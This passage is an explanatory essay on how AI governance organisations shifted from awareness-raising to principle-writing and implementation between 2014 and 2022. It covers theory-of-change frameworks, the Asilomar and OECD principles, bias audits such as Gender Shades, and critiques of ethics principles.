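# How AI governance organisations moved from raising awareness to implementation

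## What a theory of change is and why it shifts as a policy advances

AI governance means the laws, standards, institutions and company policies that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. Governments and AI companies make most of the decisions, while think-tanks, foundations and advocacy groups try to influence them from outside. Since about 2014, these outside organisations have shifted their work. Many began with awareness-raising, which means trying to make the public, experts or officials recognise a problem and its urgency. They then helped write principles and laws. Many now concentrate on implementation, meaning the detailed rules, guidance, funding, enforcement and changes in practice that put an adopted policy into effect. Some groups went the other way, towards public campaigning.

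Each of these choices rests on a theory of change, which is an organisation's account of the steps by which it expects its activities to produce the result it wants, and the assumptions behind each step. Some organisations publish this account as a diagram, while others never write it down. The OECD's *Glossary of Key Terms in Evaluation and Results-Based Management for Sustainable Development* (2024) covers both cases, since its definition includes "explicit (or implicit) assumptions" about what causes what. Unstated assumptions cause problems. Learning for Sustainability's *Using a theory of change (ToC) to better understand your program* cites the evaluation scholar Carol Weiss, who argued in 1995 that people who run complex programmes are usually unclear about the "mini-steps" between their current work and the distant goal. That makes the programme hard to evaluate and the goal harder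 to reach, because nobody is attending to the steps in the middle.

### From a briefing to a safer system

A hypothetical think tank, the Alder Institute, wants developers of the most capable AI models to test whether a model can help someone carry out a cyberattack, and to fix the model or hold it back if it can. Its staff write a briefing and present it to officials in a ministry. The briefing is an output, which is something an organisation produces, such as a report or a meeting. If the officials learn from it and draft a testing requirement, the legislature passes the requirement, a regulator enforces it, and a developer starts testing, each of those steps is an outcome, which is a change in what other people or institutions know, decide or do. The impact is the final effect on people or on risk, in this case a deployed system that gives less help to an attacker.

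Definitions differ on where outputs end and outcomes begin. INTRAC's *Outputs outcomes and impact* (2024), from a British training body for non-profit organisations, notes that some definitions count only a project's deliverables as outputs, while others also count early changes such as better understanding after a training course. The OECD classes new knowledge as an output, yet it also says that outputs lie within the control of the team doing the work. In advocacy, those two statements conflict. Alder controls what is in its briefing but not whether an official believes it, so it makes more sense to treat the official's new knowledge as an outcome. The choice matters because an organisation that counts such knowledge as an output can report success before anyone outside it has decided anything.

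Every link in Alder's chain rests on assumptions. The briefing will change what officials know only if the right officials read and trust it, and that will help only if ignorance was the obstacle. Those officials can turn this knowledge into a draft requirement only if they have the authority to propose one and a minister is willing to spend time on it. Adoption assumes that enough legislators will vote for the text and that opponents will not remove its substance first.

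After a policy is adopted, the assumptions concern different people. The regulator must have money, staff who can tell a serious test from a superficial one, and the will to act on a bad result. Complying must cost the developer less than paying a penalty or satisfying the letter of the rule with paperwork. The last assumptions are technical. The tests must detect the dangerous ability, the fix must work, and attackers must not switch to a model the law does not cover. If Alder is wrong about any of these, it could have no impact even if it was right about every political step.

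The UK government's *Magenta Book* (2026), its central guidance on evaluation, sets out the same chain from inputs through outputs and outcomes to impact, with assumptions linking each stage to the next. It also suggests writing a "negative programme theory", a list of reasons each step might not happen. The government's companion guide, *Test and Learn*, advises starting with the most uncertain or risky assumptions. For Alder, these will depend on how far the rule has advanced. The weakest assumption is that ministers will pay attention when none of them has heard of model testing, but once the requirement is law, it may be that a regulator with four staff can enforce it.

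### The policy cycle

*Beyond the Win* (Stachowiak, Robles and colleagues, 2016) uses a common five-stage model to describe how far a policy has got. In agenda setting, a problem gains public and official attention. In formulation, legislators and civil servants devise ways of dealing with it. Adoption is the formal acceptance of one of these, usually as legislation or rules. In implementation, government agencies establish procedures, write guidance and distribute money. In evaluation, analysts inside and outside government judge whether the policy is dealing with the problem, and may recommend changes to any of the earlier stages.

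A policy can move backwards from any point on the circular diagram. A new government may reopen an adopted law. A regulator may find that a definition cannot be applied and send it back to the drafters. The advocates whom Stachowiak and colleagues interviewed tried to keep their contacts among legislators "warm" after a victory because they feared that a later legislature would undo it.

One of the cases in *Beyond the Win* shows what a group can lose by stopping work once a policy is adopted. Advocates in a US state used a late opening in the legislative session to win $70,000 in start-up money for children's summer meals, but did not follow up properly with the education agency that wrote the grant rules. Under those rules, school districts that applied could fund only half of the equipment they needed, because they would also use it during the school year. In another state, advocates for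 an early learning programme helped to develop the regulations, found districts willing to go first as examples for the rest, and brought in private funders to pay for monitoring. That programme succeeded, but the comparison somewhat overstates the effect of the advocates' follow-up, since the programme was also cost-neutral, was phased in over several years, and already had a pilot running in one of the state's largest districts.

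The study interviewed only 11 people from nine organisations, all working on US state or federal policy, but their accounts give a fairly concrete picture of how the work changes after adoption. Technical knowledge matters much more, because a legislator needs a reason to vote yes, whereas an agency official needs to know why the drafters set a minimum standard at three and what will go wrong if states apply it differently. New parties become involved, including the agencies, intermediary organisations and the people the policy is for, and the side that lost the vote often continues its fight during rulemaking. Decisions can also move from a national legislature to a local body where the advocates know nobody. Most interviewees disliked the word "watchdog" and preferred to work with agencies as partners. They also saw implementation work as running alongside the campaign for adoption rather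 than following it.

An organisation's theory of change has to account for agencies' own motives. Stachowiak and colleagues draw on James Q. Wilson's book *Bureaucracy*, in which agency heads protect their autonomy and avoid tasks that invite outside scrutiny. Wilson also sorted agencies by what their managers can observe. Where managers can see the daily work but not its results, as at the US workplace safety regulator, rigorous procedure takes the place of results. An AI regulator could easily end up in that position, because it can count the test reports it receives but not the attacks that never happened. If Alder assumes that an active regulator is an effective one, that assumption is likely to be wrong in this situation.

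### Audiences and the change sought

The policy cycle shows what stage a policy has reached, but not whom an organisation should be talking to or what it should want from them. *The Advocacy Strategy Framework* (Coffman and Beer, 2015) addresses both questions with a one-page grid, which Coffman first published in 2008. The horizontal axis shows three audiences: the public, influencers (the media, business, other advocacy groups, political advisers) and decision makers (elected officials, administrators, judges). The vertical axis shows the change the organisation seeks in them, from awareness through will to action. The framework places typical tactics on the grid according to whom they reach and how far they can realistically move that audience. Public awareness campaigns and polling are in the bottom left corner, while lobbying, litigation and regulatory feedback (comments to officials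 on rules and regulations) are at the action end.

Awareness seldom produces action by itself, so the middle level, "will", has to come between them. It has five components. People must hold an opinion on the issue, hold it strongly, and find the issue relevant enough to affect their political choices. They must also know how to act and be willing to accept the downsides of acting. A legislator might agree fairly strongly with Alder that untested models are dangerous and still do nothing because no voter has ever raised the issue, in which case another briefing on the danger would not help.

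Coffman and Beer designed the grid because advocates complained that the usual diagrams of boxes and arrows were too linear and too far removed from context. It can also be used to track an organisation over time. When Alder turns from legislators to the regulator, it may have to go back to raising awareness, because the regulator's new staff have never read the briefing. Moving to implementation can thus involve a lot of work educating a different audience. The grid fits AI policy less well in its treatment of companies, which it lists as influencers of policy. Under a testing law, a developer's engineers have to change their conduct, but the grid has no column for them.

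### Why the best use of effort moves

A calculation with illustrative figures shows why an organisation might rationally change its work as a policy advances. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the legislature considers Alder's rule, a 50% chance that it adopts the rule if it considers it, and a 40% chance that the rule is faithfully implemented if adopted. The chance that all three happen is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.04, or 4%.

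| Situation | Considered | Adopted, if considered | Faithfully implemented, if adopted | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| More awareness-raising | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.06 |
| More implementation work | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.06 |
| Both | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.09 |
| Rule already adopted | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.40 |
| Rule already adopted, more implementation work | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.60 |

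Awareness-raising and implementation work each add 0.02 at the start, because each raises its own figure by half. Together they add 0.05, more than the 0.04 from adding their separate gains, because better implementation is worth more when the rule is more likely to exist. This is a reason to do some of both from early on, or for two organisations to divide the work.

After adoption, the first two chances are certainties, so the same implementation work that added 0.02 at the start now adds 0.2. Further awareness-raising adds almost nothing, because the legislature has already considered and passed the rule. Alder's old strategy is now a poor one, even if its staff made no earlier mistakes.

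A threat of repeal can reverse the ranking. If the adopted rule has only a 0.5 chance of surviving the next election, the overall figure falls to 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. A public campaign that raises the chance of survival to 0.8 would increase the figure to 0.32, while raising faithful implementation to 0.6 instead would increase it to 0.30. A group would then have a slightly better case for returning to campaigning.

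The most serious of the model's many simplifications is that it changes one figure while holding the others fixed. Multiplying the chances is valid because each is conditional on the step before, but work at one stage often changes the chance of success at the next. A loud campaign might raise the chance of consideration to 0.3 but also turn the issue into a partisan dispute, cutting the chance of adoption to 0.3. The overall chance would then be 0.036, slightly lower than if Alder had done nothing. Vague wording may help a bill pass the legislature but leave the regulator with nothing to enforce. Work at one stage can also help later ones, as when early talks with a regulator produce a text that is easier both to pass and to apply.

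The model also leaves out the cost of each gain, the time it takes, and what other organisations would have done anyway. It treats implementation as either faithful or not, although a regulator may enforce half of a rule well. It does not cover impact, and a faithfully implemented rule could still be a bad one. Real figures would be difficult to estimate, and practitioners have tended to use looser frameworks. The Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Assessing Advocacy* describes one with nine conditions for successful advocacy, such as a mobilised public and powerful champions inside government. One group used it to estimate the prospects of a campaign on oil shale.

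### A change of strategy or a change of wording

There are good reasons for moving to implementation, so an organisation can easily cite them without changing its strategy. Funders like the word, and a research programme is easy to rename. But real revision is also normal in this kind of work. *Advocacy Evaluation* (2012), an article in *Health Promotion Practice*, treats evaluation as an ongoing process aimed at adjusting strategy. A new mission statement is therefore weak evidence of whether the strategy has changed. A real change means that the organisation now relies on a different assumption about what prevents its work from achieving the result. Alder used to assume that officials did not know about the danger. If it has changed strategy, it now assumes something else, perhaps that the regulator knows and cannot cope.

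Outsiders can look for evidence of such a change. The best evidence is the budget, because money spent on a two-year secondment in the regulator's office cannot also pay for a conference. If Alder announces an "implementation programme" but still divides its spending the same way between public reports, events and technical work, it has most likely changed only its wording. The next best evidence is staff skills. Commenting on draft guidance requires lawyers, people who have run model tests, and people who have worked in an agency. A team of communications specialists and general policy researchers will struggle to do it, whatever the programme is called.

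The audience can be read from the work itself. A paper on how the regulator should grade test reports, sent to the regulator's staff during a consultation, belongs to a different strategy from a paper on the same subject written for newspapers. Measures of success show what the leadership believes it is paying for. Alder might go on reporting downloads, media mentions and meetings held. Or it might start to report which clauses of the guidance changed after its comments, whether the regulator filled its technical posts, and whether developers began to run tests they had not run before. (Whether Alder caused any of that is a separate problem, for methods of evaluation.)

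None of these signs is reliable alone. A grant may tie money to a purpose the organisation has privately given up, hiring can lag a year behind a decision, and a new lawyer may have been hired for reasons unrelated to strategy. The signs can also point to an unannounced change, as when a group keeps its old mission statement for years while its staff spend most of their week on regulatory consultations. When budget, skills, audiences and measures have all moved in the same direction, the change is almost certainly real, even if the organisation's website doesn't reflect it.

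## 2014 to 2018: persuading experts and officials that AI needed governing

The first organisations in this field had little money and few allies. *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a 2015 review by the US grantmaker Open Philanthropy, listed five small institutes working on risks from future AI systems. The Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California each had about $1 million a year. The other three were too new to have published figures.

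Most officials were not thinking about AI. Even in 2018, a state law enforcement official told researchers at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center that "no one in my office is thinking about these issues" (*Global Governance and Inclusion*, 2018). The researchers also met regulators from a Pacific island nation where each agency's IT department was buying AI without a basic understanding of it or any way to check that it was fair and accurate.

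The early groups therefore put attention and legitimacy ahead of policy. Few of them wrote this reasoning down, but their choice of audience implies it. An official who heard that advanced AI might be dangerous would probably ask an AI researcher whether to take the idea seriously, and a dismissive answer could end the matter. On the grid in *The Advocacy Strategy Framework*, the groups were starting with influencers. Those that worried about future systems mostly wanted AI researchers to do more research. Open Philanthropy thought it was too early to call for regulation, because people didn't yet understand the risks or the policy options well.

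### Puerto Rico and the open letter

The Future of Life Institute, a volunteer group that began work in 2014, held its first conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. It brought leading AI developers from universities and companies together with experts in economics, law and ethics to identify useful research. To encourage candour, the organisers admitted no media and let nobody share a speaker's statements without permission (Future of Life Institute, *AI conference*, 2015). Researchers had some reason to want privacy. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who later directed Oxford's Center for the Governance of AI, repeated a story about a doctoral student and supervisor who ran into each other at the conference, neither having realised that the other was interested in AI safety (Wiblin and Harris, *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*, 2018).

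An open letter made some of this private interest public. By 11 January 2015 it had more than 70 signatories, including the president of the main AI research association and all three founders of DeepMind, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, pioneers of the technique behind most modern AI, also signed. The Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) reproduces the letter, which recommended more research to make AI systems "robust and beneficial" but, unlike the best-known open letter of 2023, did not call for any work to stop.

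The letter eventually had 11,251 signatures, but the first 70 probably mattered much more than the rest. It was meant to show that respected AI researchers took the subject seriously, and a few dozen famous names were enough for that. Its mild wording made it easy to sign, but also left Open Philanthropy unable to tell whether the signatories believed that losing control of advanced AI was a problem worth studying. Open Philanthropy argued that the letter was a reason for concern either way, because experts were either worried about the problem or had signed without engaging with the question. The second half of that argument is weak, because people might sign a broad letter because they care about some other part of it, and their doing so is little evidence of how large this risk is.

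Within days, on 15 January, Elon Musk gave the institute $10 million for research. In a statement carried by Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015), he pointed to the signatories: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important." He had also attended the conference (CSER, 2015). But Musk was already an adviser to CSER, so the events of that January explain the timing and form of his gift better than they explain his concern about AI.

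The institute then invited research proposals and received about 300, asking for nearly $100 million. *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) announced that 37 teams would share about $7 million. Open Philanthropy contributed $1,186,000 of this. It thought the projects it paid for would almost certainly not have won money from this competition otherwise, though some might have found it elsewhere. It was pleased with the result but noted that there were fewer very strong proposals than the institute's estimates had suggested, that some good applicants from leading institutions had withdrawn, and that deep learning, already at the cutting edge of AI research, was under-represented among the winners.

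### The Asilomar principles

Two years later, the Future of Life Institute tried to turn agreement that AI needed study into agreement on how people should develop and use it. Before a conference at Asilomar, California, in January 2017, its staff collected existing proposals, condensed them into a list and surveyed attendees. There, small groups rewrote the list, sometimes producing several versions of one principle, and then everyone voted on every version. Each of the 23 final principles was supported by at least 90% of participants, according to the institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017). They cover privacy, shared prosperity, avoiding an arms race in autonomous weapons, and designing highly autonomous systems so that their goals match human values.

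A 90% threshold is demanding, but it applied to agreement on wording among people the organisers had invited. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, signed the principles and agreed with the literal text of one against assuming any upper limit on future AI. But it still bothered him because he thought it distracted people from nearer problems such as job losses and implied that superhuman AI was an imminent danger.

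The clearest official response came from California. California State Legislature's *ACR 215* (2018) supported the principles as "guiding values" for AI development and public policy. It passed the Assembly in June and the Senate, unanimously, on 30 August. This was an outcome in the sense of the previous section, since a legislature had taken a formal decision, but it committed the state to little. The Future of Life Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) called the vote historic while conceding that the principles created no enforceable rules. An analysis by the California State Assembly described a later resolution as "virtually identical" to the first and gave no sign that anyone had needed to act in between. The institute's claims that the principles are the "most widely adopted" of their kind, and among the most influential, rest on endorsements like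 this one rather than on evidence that a developer changed a system because of them.

### The Global Civic Debate

The Future Society, which began at the Harvard Kennedy School and later turned to detailed work on AI legislation, tried to reach a much wider audience. From September 2017 to March 2018 it ran an online debate in five languages, alongside 21 online and offline events. Its 17 partners included France's data protection authority and the research arm of the Chinese company Tencent. In *Interview Of The Week* (The Innovator, 2018), Cyrus Hodes, one of the organisers, said the purpose was to use "collective intelligence" in shaping how AI affects everyone. A Harvard event notice, RCC's *Civic Debate on the Policy Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, described the aim as helping to shape global AI policy. The implied theory was that people would learn by taking part, that the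 organisers could distil their proposals into recommendations, and that governments would listen because the ideas came from a broad public.

The Future Society's *A Global Civic Debate on Governing the Rise of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) gives the participation figures:

| Measure | Total |
|---|---|
| Page views | 70,390 |
| Participants | 2,200 |
| People who wrote something | 702 |
| Written proposals | 1,291 |
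| Votes | 2,074 |
| Learning hours | 2,525 |

About a third of participants wrote something, which is high for an online consultation, but the average participant cast fewer than one vote and spent little more than an hour learning. The organisers' total of "more than 3,300 contributions" matches the sum of proposals and votes, so probably more than half of them were votes. The debate was meant to represent world opinion, but its 2,200 participants were a small, self-selected and unrepresentative group.

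The recommendations were ambitious and broad. They included an intergovernmental panel on AI modelled on the UN's climate panel, a centre to apply AI to the UN's development goals, international technical standards, and possible treaties on data and autonomous weapons. Others called for a global data exchange, lifelong training for workers, and involving film-makers in governance discussions because of their influence on the public. Few named an institution to act or set a deadline. The Future Society promised to work with governments to turn the community's views into policy, and cited a roundtable in Dubai that it was developing with the United Arab Emirates. But the roundtable first met in February 2018, before the debate had ended, so the debate's recommendations cannot have caused it.

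### Correcting misunderstandings about risk

Researchers were also trying to make the subject intellectually respectable. Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* had drawn wide attention to the dangers of advanced AI. By early 2017, according to the Future of Humanity Institute, he and co-authors had published reports on race dynamics and openness in AI development, and on what good policy would need to achieve. These reports gave academics specific claims to dispute instead of a general warning.

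In *Governing the AI Revolution*, a talk to machine learning researchers, Dafoe began by arguing that people who draw attention to a technology's risks need only think that "there are risks which attention could mitigate", even if they believe the technology is beneficial overall and disaster is unlikely. This mattered with his audience because researchers who hear a warning as an attack on their field have a reason to reject it. Dafoe also described three mistakes about an uncertain future: being too sure that something will happen, being too sure that it will not, and concluding from the uncertainty that studying it is useless.

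Dafoe made a related point in later slides, *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance*, with a story from the physicist Leo Szilard. In 1939 Enrico Fermi put the chance of a nuclear chain reaction at about 10% and thought the conservative course was to play it down. Szilard thought the conservative course was to assume it would happen and take precautions. The story justifies preparing for an unlikely danger when the precautions are small, but leaves open how much to prepare.

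Dafoe argued from existing technology as well as from speculation about superhuman machines. He told Wiblin and Harris that the AI of 2017, given more data and computing power but no better algorithms, could cause mass unemployment, concentrate markets in a few firms, enable universal surveillance and expose the submarines on which nuclear deterrence depends.

### Evidence of present harm

Another group of researchers and advocates started from systems already in use. The Berkman Klein Center and the MIT Media Lab gathered 120 people in May 2017. The Center's *AI Advance* records that they used "AI" broadly, to cover complex decision-making algorithms fed by public and private data. On that definition, AI was already affecting people's lives and somebody was responsible for it.

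The AI Now Institute became the best-known organisation in this tradition. Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, and Meredith Whittaker, then at Google, began it with a symposium that the White House co-hosted in July 2016, and established it at New York University in 2017. They could draw on a growing body of measurements, including *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), which examined the risk scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in one Florida county. Among defendants who did not reoffend, 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants had been labelled higher risk. The software's vendor replied that a given score predicted reoffending about equally well for both groups. These findings could both be true, so the argument moved from whether the software was accurate to which kind of fairness a court should demand.

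AI Now used such cases to make demands of particular institutions. Its 2017 report urged agencies in criminal justice, health care, welfare and education to stop using "black box" systems, whose workings outsiders cannot examine. In 2018 AI Now proposed that, before using an algorithm, public agencies assess its effects and let outside researchers examine it. It also pressed for strict regulation of facial recognition, arguing that a more accurate system could still be used for surveillance.

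The best evidence that this kind of work changed conduct comes from an audit of commercial software. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three companies' programs for identifying gender from photographs. Their error rates were as high as 34.7% for darker-skinned women but no higher than 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. When *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test, all three companies had substantially reduced their errors for darker-skinned women. Amazon, which the first audit had left out, had an error rate of about 31% for the same group. Amazon's earlier rate is unknown, so the comparison is imperfect, but it links a publication to a change in products much more closely than a count of signatures could.

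Such methods suit harms that have already happened to identifiable people. People worried about future AI could not audit systems that did not yet exist, so they had to rely on argument, analogy and expert opinion. The two traditions competed for attention, as Weld's complaint shows, but both were concerned about surveillance, privacy and autonomous weapons.

### What can be traced to the early work

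Some new institutions were clearly connected to these efforts. The 2015 grants helped pay for a joint Oxford and Cambridge centre on AI policy. On 10 January 2017, according to the Berkman Klein Center, the Knight Foundation announced the Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund, which supported research on AI's effects on society. Large AI companies had founded the Partnership on AI a few months earlier. By 2018, Dafoe's centre in Oxford had almost a dozen people, in a field that had barely existed two years before.

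Open Philanthropy's conversion is harder to attribute. Its staff paused their investigation when they heard about the Puerto Rico conference, attended it, and named AI risk a priority that March. *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence: The Philanthropic Opportunity*, a 2016 post by its head, Holden Karnofsky, made the subject a major focus for the year. An article from the same year, *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, credited the Future of Life Institute with partly winning him over, and so with prompting a grant for a new research centre under the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell. The order of events fits that account, but Karnofsky had been writing about the subject since 2012, and his post attributed his change of mind to new views on how soon powerful AI might arrive and to conversations about technical problems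 worth solving.

Progress in AI also raised awareness. Dafoe had planned to work on AI once he had tenure, but brought the plan forward in 2016 after DeepMind's AlphaGo program mastered the board game Go. He thought both AlphaGo and Bostrom's book had a huge effect on public awareness. Any estimate of what the conferences achieved has to allow for the interest that advances like AlphaGo would have created anyway.

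Karnofsky's post also describes a rough check on expert opinion. He and his colleagues sought conversations with 35 AI researchers, particularly sceptics, and spoke to 25. They met less hostility than expected, although a few prominent likely sceptics declined to talk. As of 2016, most of the researchers they had met seemed broadly supportive but had spent little time on the subject.

### Could warnings make things worse?

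Some people raising awareness feared it would backfire. Karnofsky thought publicity had already contributed to crude media coverage, which could lead to premature regulation. Such rules might slow useful AI or drive research underground or abroad, and the prospect of them could turn AI researchers against any discussion of risk. He also thought that people whom a foundation paid to think about the misuse of AI would have an incentive to draw as much attention to it as possible.

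Dafoe worried about an arms race. A government that believes another sees AI as strategically decisive has to plan for the other's behaviour, even if it doubts that AI is decisive. His example was Vladimir Putin's remark that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. Putin seems to have made it off the cuff while talking to students about their science projects, and added that Russia would share its AI with the world. The media repeated the first part and mostly ignored the second. Dafoe recommended choosing words carefully, for instance by describing a problem of coordination between countries in which safety might suffer. That is sensible advice, but speakers have little control over what others repeat, as the Putin case shows.

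In response to the fear of bad regulation, Open Philanthropy argued that governments might regulate AI whether or not foundations paid attention, and that careful analysis would make any rules better and unnecessary ones less likely. Karnofsky added in 2016 that the risk of premature regulation was already real, and that he would consider funding institutions even if they only argued against intervention for the foreseeable future. Both acknowledged that these were guesses, and these arguments are a much stronger case for expert analysis than for public alarm. They also depended on having enough people who could do the analysis before governments began to act, and in 2018 there were still very few.

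## 2018 to 2022: writing principles, entering institutions and building a field

Governments began to act on AI before the field was ready. From 2018 the European Commission, several national governments and the OECD, whose members are mostly rich democracies, appointed groups of experts to advise them on AI. Each group needed members and had to produce a text, which gave outside organisations a chance to influence policy that had hardly existed three years earlier. Some organisations joined the groups and worked on agreed principles, because they thought governments and companies that endorsed a principle would then apply it. Others thought the most important decisions were still years away, and funded people who could advise on those decisions when they came.

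### Seats in the new bodies

The EU's High-Level Expert Group on AI published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in April 2019. In May 2018, the OECD's digital policy committee had agreed to form an expert group, and the OECD intended the work to lead to a formal recommendation in 2019. On 22 May 2019, the OECD's 36 members and six other countries signed up to the recommendation, usually known as the OECD AI Principles (AIhub, *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence*, 2019). A month later, G20 leaders in Osaka welcomed a set of principles drawn from the same text, according to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

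Canada and France led the launch of the Global Partnership on AI in June 2020, which was meant to close the gap between theory and practice through research and applied projects. In November 2021, UNESCO's member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which extended formal agreement far beyond the OECD's membership.

The OECD lists 55 members of its expert group. National delegations and the European Commission supplied 33. Business had four seats, trade unions and civil society had two each, and the technical community had one. The other 13 members were invited experts, including staff from DeepMind, OpenAI, MIT and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, as well as Nicolas Miailhe, whose AI Initiative belonged to The Future Society. Marc Rotenberg of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US campaign group, held one of the civil society seats.

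A seat in the expert group gave an organisation influence over wording, but governments kept the final decision. The Berkman Klein Center's *What are the OECD Principles on AI?* (2019) describes the experts' proposals as material that the OECD reviewed and developed further. The group had 55 members, so outsiders can rarely trace a phrase to one of them. No member can take credit for the existence of the recommendation either, because the OECD had planned one before the group met. The access lasted, however, because in July 2019 the same committee agreed to create a standing network of experts, which first met in early 2020 (OECD's *Guidelines for ONE AI members* (2024)).

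### One principle's route to a government commitment

Explicability shows how quickly an idea could spread among these bodies. It requires that people can understand how an AI system reaches its results and that someone is responsible for them. AI4People, a European project, published it as one of five principles in November 2018. The EU's expert group included it among its four principles in April 2019. In May the OECD text divided it between "transparency and explainability" and "accountability", and 42 governments adopted both. *From What to How* (Morley, Floridi and colleagues, 2019) compares the AI4People list with later ones. The resemblance doesn't prove that one group copied another, since dozens of documents already contained something similar.

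The EU group also translated its principles into more practical requirements. In the version that Morley and colleagues adapted, explicability requires developers to document the data and processes behind a system's decisions, and to be able to explain both the technical process and the human decisions around it.

The OECD text is not legally binding, as *OECD Revises its AI principles in the Era of Generative AI Proliferation* notes, and Morley and colleagues warned that a country or company could switch to a different set of principles whenever that was convenient. The text calls on "AI actors", including the organisations that build and run the systems, to put its five principles into effect. Governments have a separate list of five recommendations, which cover research funding, digital infrastructure, the policy environment, workers' skills and international cooperation. This division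 makes it easy to miss that a government could make progress on all five recommendations without any company explaining a decision.

The OECD's June 2021 report on the state of implementation examined how countries were carrying out the five recommendations to governments. Another OECD expert group worked on implementing trustworthy AI, with a survey scheduled for the summer of 2020 and a progress report for that autumn. Both efforts were reasonable for an intergovernmental body, but neither gave a regulator the job of enforcing the principle of explicability. In the Alder Institute's chain, explicability had reached adoption but not the next link.

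Conditions inside companies were no more promising. Morley and colleagues cite interviews at five firms building AI. Developers there knew that ethics might matter, but their employers seemed to give them no tools or methods for acting on it. The interviews came too early to test the effect of the OECD text, but they show how much company practice needed to change. In November 2019, six months after the OECD adopted its principles, participants in a session at the UN's Internet Governance Forum were still discussing how to put them into practice (Digital Watch's *Artificial Intelligence* (2019)).

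### What 84 documents agreed on

By 2019 there were so many sets of principles that researchers had begun to study them collectively. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) produced the most widely used count. No database of such documents existed, so they started from four web pages that listed guidelines, searched Google for six phrases such as "AI principles" and "ethical AI", and followed the citations in what they found. They kept adding documents until 23 April 2019 and ended with 84, of which 88% had appeared after 2016. One researcher tagged the relevant passages, and two then grouped the tags into eleven principles.

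No principle appeared in all 84 documents, but five appeared in more than half.

| Principle | Documents | Share | Some of the terms counted together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 | 87% | Explainability, disclosure, communication |
| Justice and fairness | 68 | 81% | Equality, absence of bias, access, redress |
| Non-maleficence (avoiding harm) | 60 | 71% | Safety, security, prevention |
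| Responsibility | 60 | 71% | Accountability, liability, integrity |
| Privacy | 47 | 56% | Personal or private information |

The last column gives some reason for caution about the others. A document counts towards transparency whether it recommends that a company publish its source code or tell customers they are talking to a machine. Jobin and colleagues gave as much space to the disagreements as to the totals. The documents differed over what each principle meant, why it mattered, whom and what it applied to, and how to carry it out. Data protection offices and non-profits tended to propose audits to improve transparency, while technical solutions came mostly from companies. Some of the proposed measures also conflicted. Larger and more varied datasets might reduce bias, but collecting them makes it harder to give individuals control over their own data.

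The sample was lopsided too. Companies issued 19 of the documents, government agencies 18 and non-profit organisations seven. The United States and Britain together accounted for 34. No African or South American country appeared in its own right, probably partly because the search covered only English, German, French, Italian and Greek. The agreement was wider than the sample suggests. Three days after the OECD's announcement, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which has Chinese government backing, released 15 principles that Morley and colleagues found remarkably similar to the Western lists.

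Jobin and colleagues concluded that the next step had to be translating principles into practice. If most of the 84 documents they reviewed already agreed on the broad principles, another would add very little.

### Why agreement might change nothing

Mittelstadt, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, doubted in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019) that even a well-written principle would do much by itself. Many lists of AI principles resembled the four classic principles of medical ethics, and their supporters found this encouraging. Mittelstadt replied that the principles work in medicine because of conditions that AI development lacks.

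Doctors share the aim of protecting the patient's health and have a legal duty to put the patient's interests first. A company's developers have no equivalent of the patient, and the company's main duty is to its shareholders. Doctors have also long debated what a good doctor does, and the profession has detailed codes that it revised after scandals. Medical ethics committees, professional boards and licensing bodies turn broad commitments into rules for particular cases. A negligent doctor can lose the right to practise, whereas a software engineer expelled from a professional association can keep working.

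Mittelstadt argued that without those institutions, a word such as "fairness" hides disagreement that comes out only when somebody tries to apply it. In the dispute over *Machine Bias*, for example, both the journalists and the vendor of the risk scores could have signed a commitment to fairness and still disagreed about whether the software met it. A developer gives up nothing by signing and may improve its reputation. Signatures can also give policymakers a reason not to regulate.

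Mittelstadt also had evidence about the effects of codes of ethics. A study of the code of the Association for Computing Machinery, one of the largest professional bodies in computing, found that it had little effect on the decisions of software engineers and students. A meta-analysis covering many professions found that merely having a code had no discernible effect. Codes made a difference where organisations enforced them and built them into their culture. This evidence supports the argument much more strongly than the comparison with medicine, which could only suggest that a code would fail, and it applies as directly to company principles as to professional ones.

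The comparison with medicine can also be used to defend AI principles. By Mittelstadt's own account, medicine acquired its safeguards slowly and often after disasters. The Nuremberg Code followed Nazi experiments on prisoners, and US research law followed the Tuskegee study and other abuses. The medical profession had written codes long before most of its present safeguards existed, so their absence from AI in 2019 was a reason to build them and perhaps less of a reason to give up on principles. Mittelstadt largely agreed. He recommended licensing the developers of high-risk systems, such as facial recognition for the police, and giving researchers access to commercial development to study real cases. He also asked the groups writing principles to define their "pathways to impact", or theory of change.

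### Tools that developers could not use

One option was to give developers something more useful than a list of values. To find out what tools already existed, Morley and colleagues searched academic databases and Google, checked more than 1,000 results and reviewed 425 sources. They placed the tools on a grid of five principles and seven stages of development, from the business case to monitoring a system in use. A developer worried about privacy while collecting training data could look for tools in the corresponding square.

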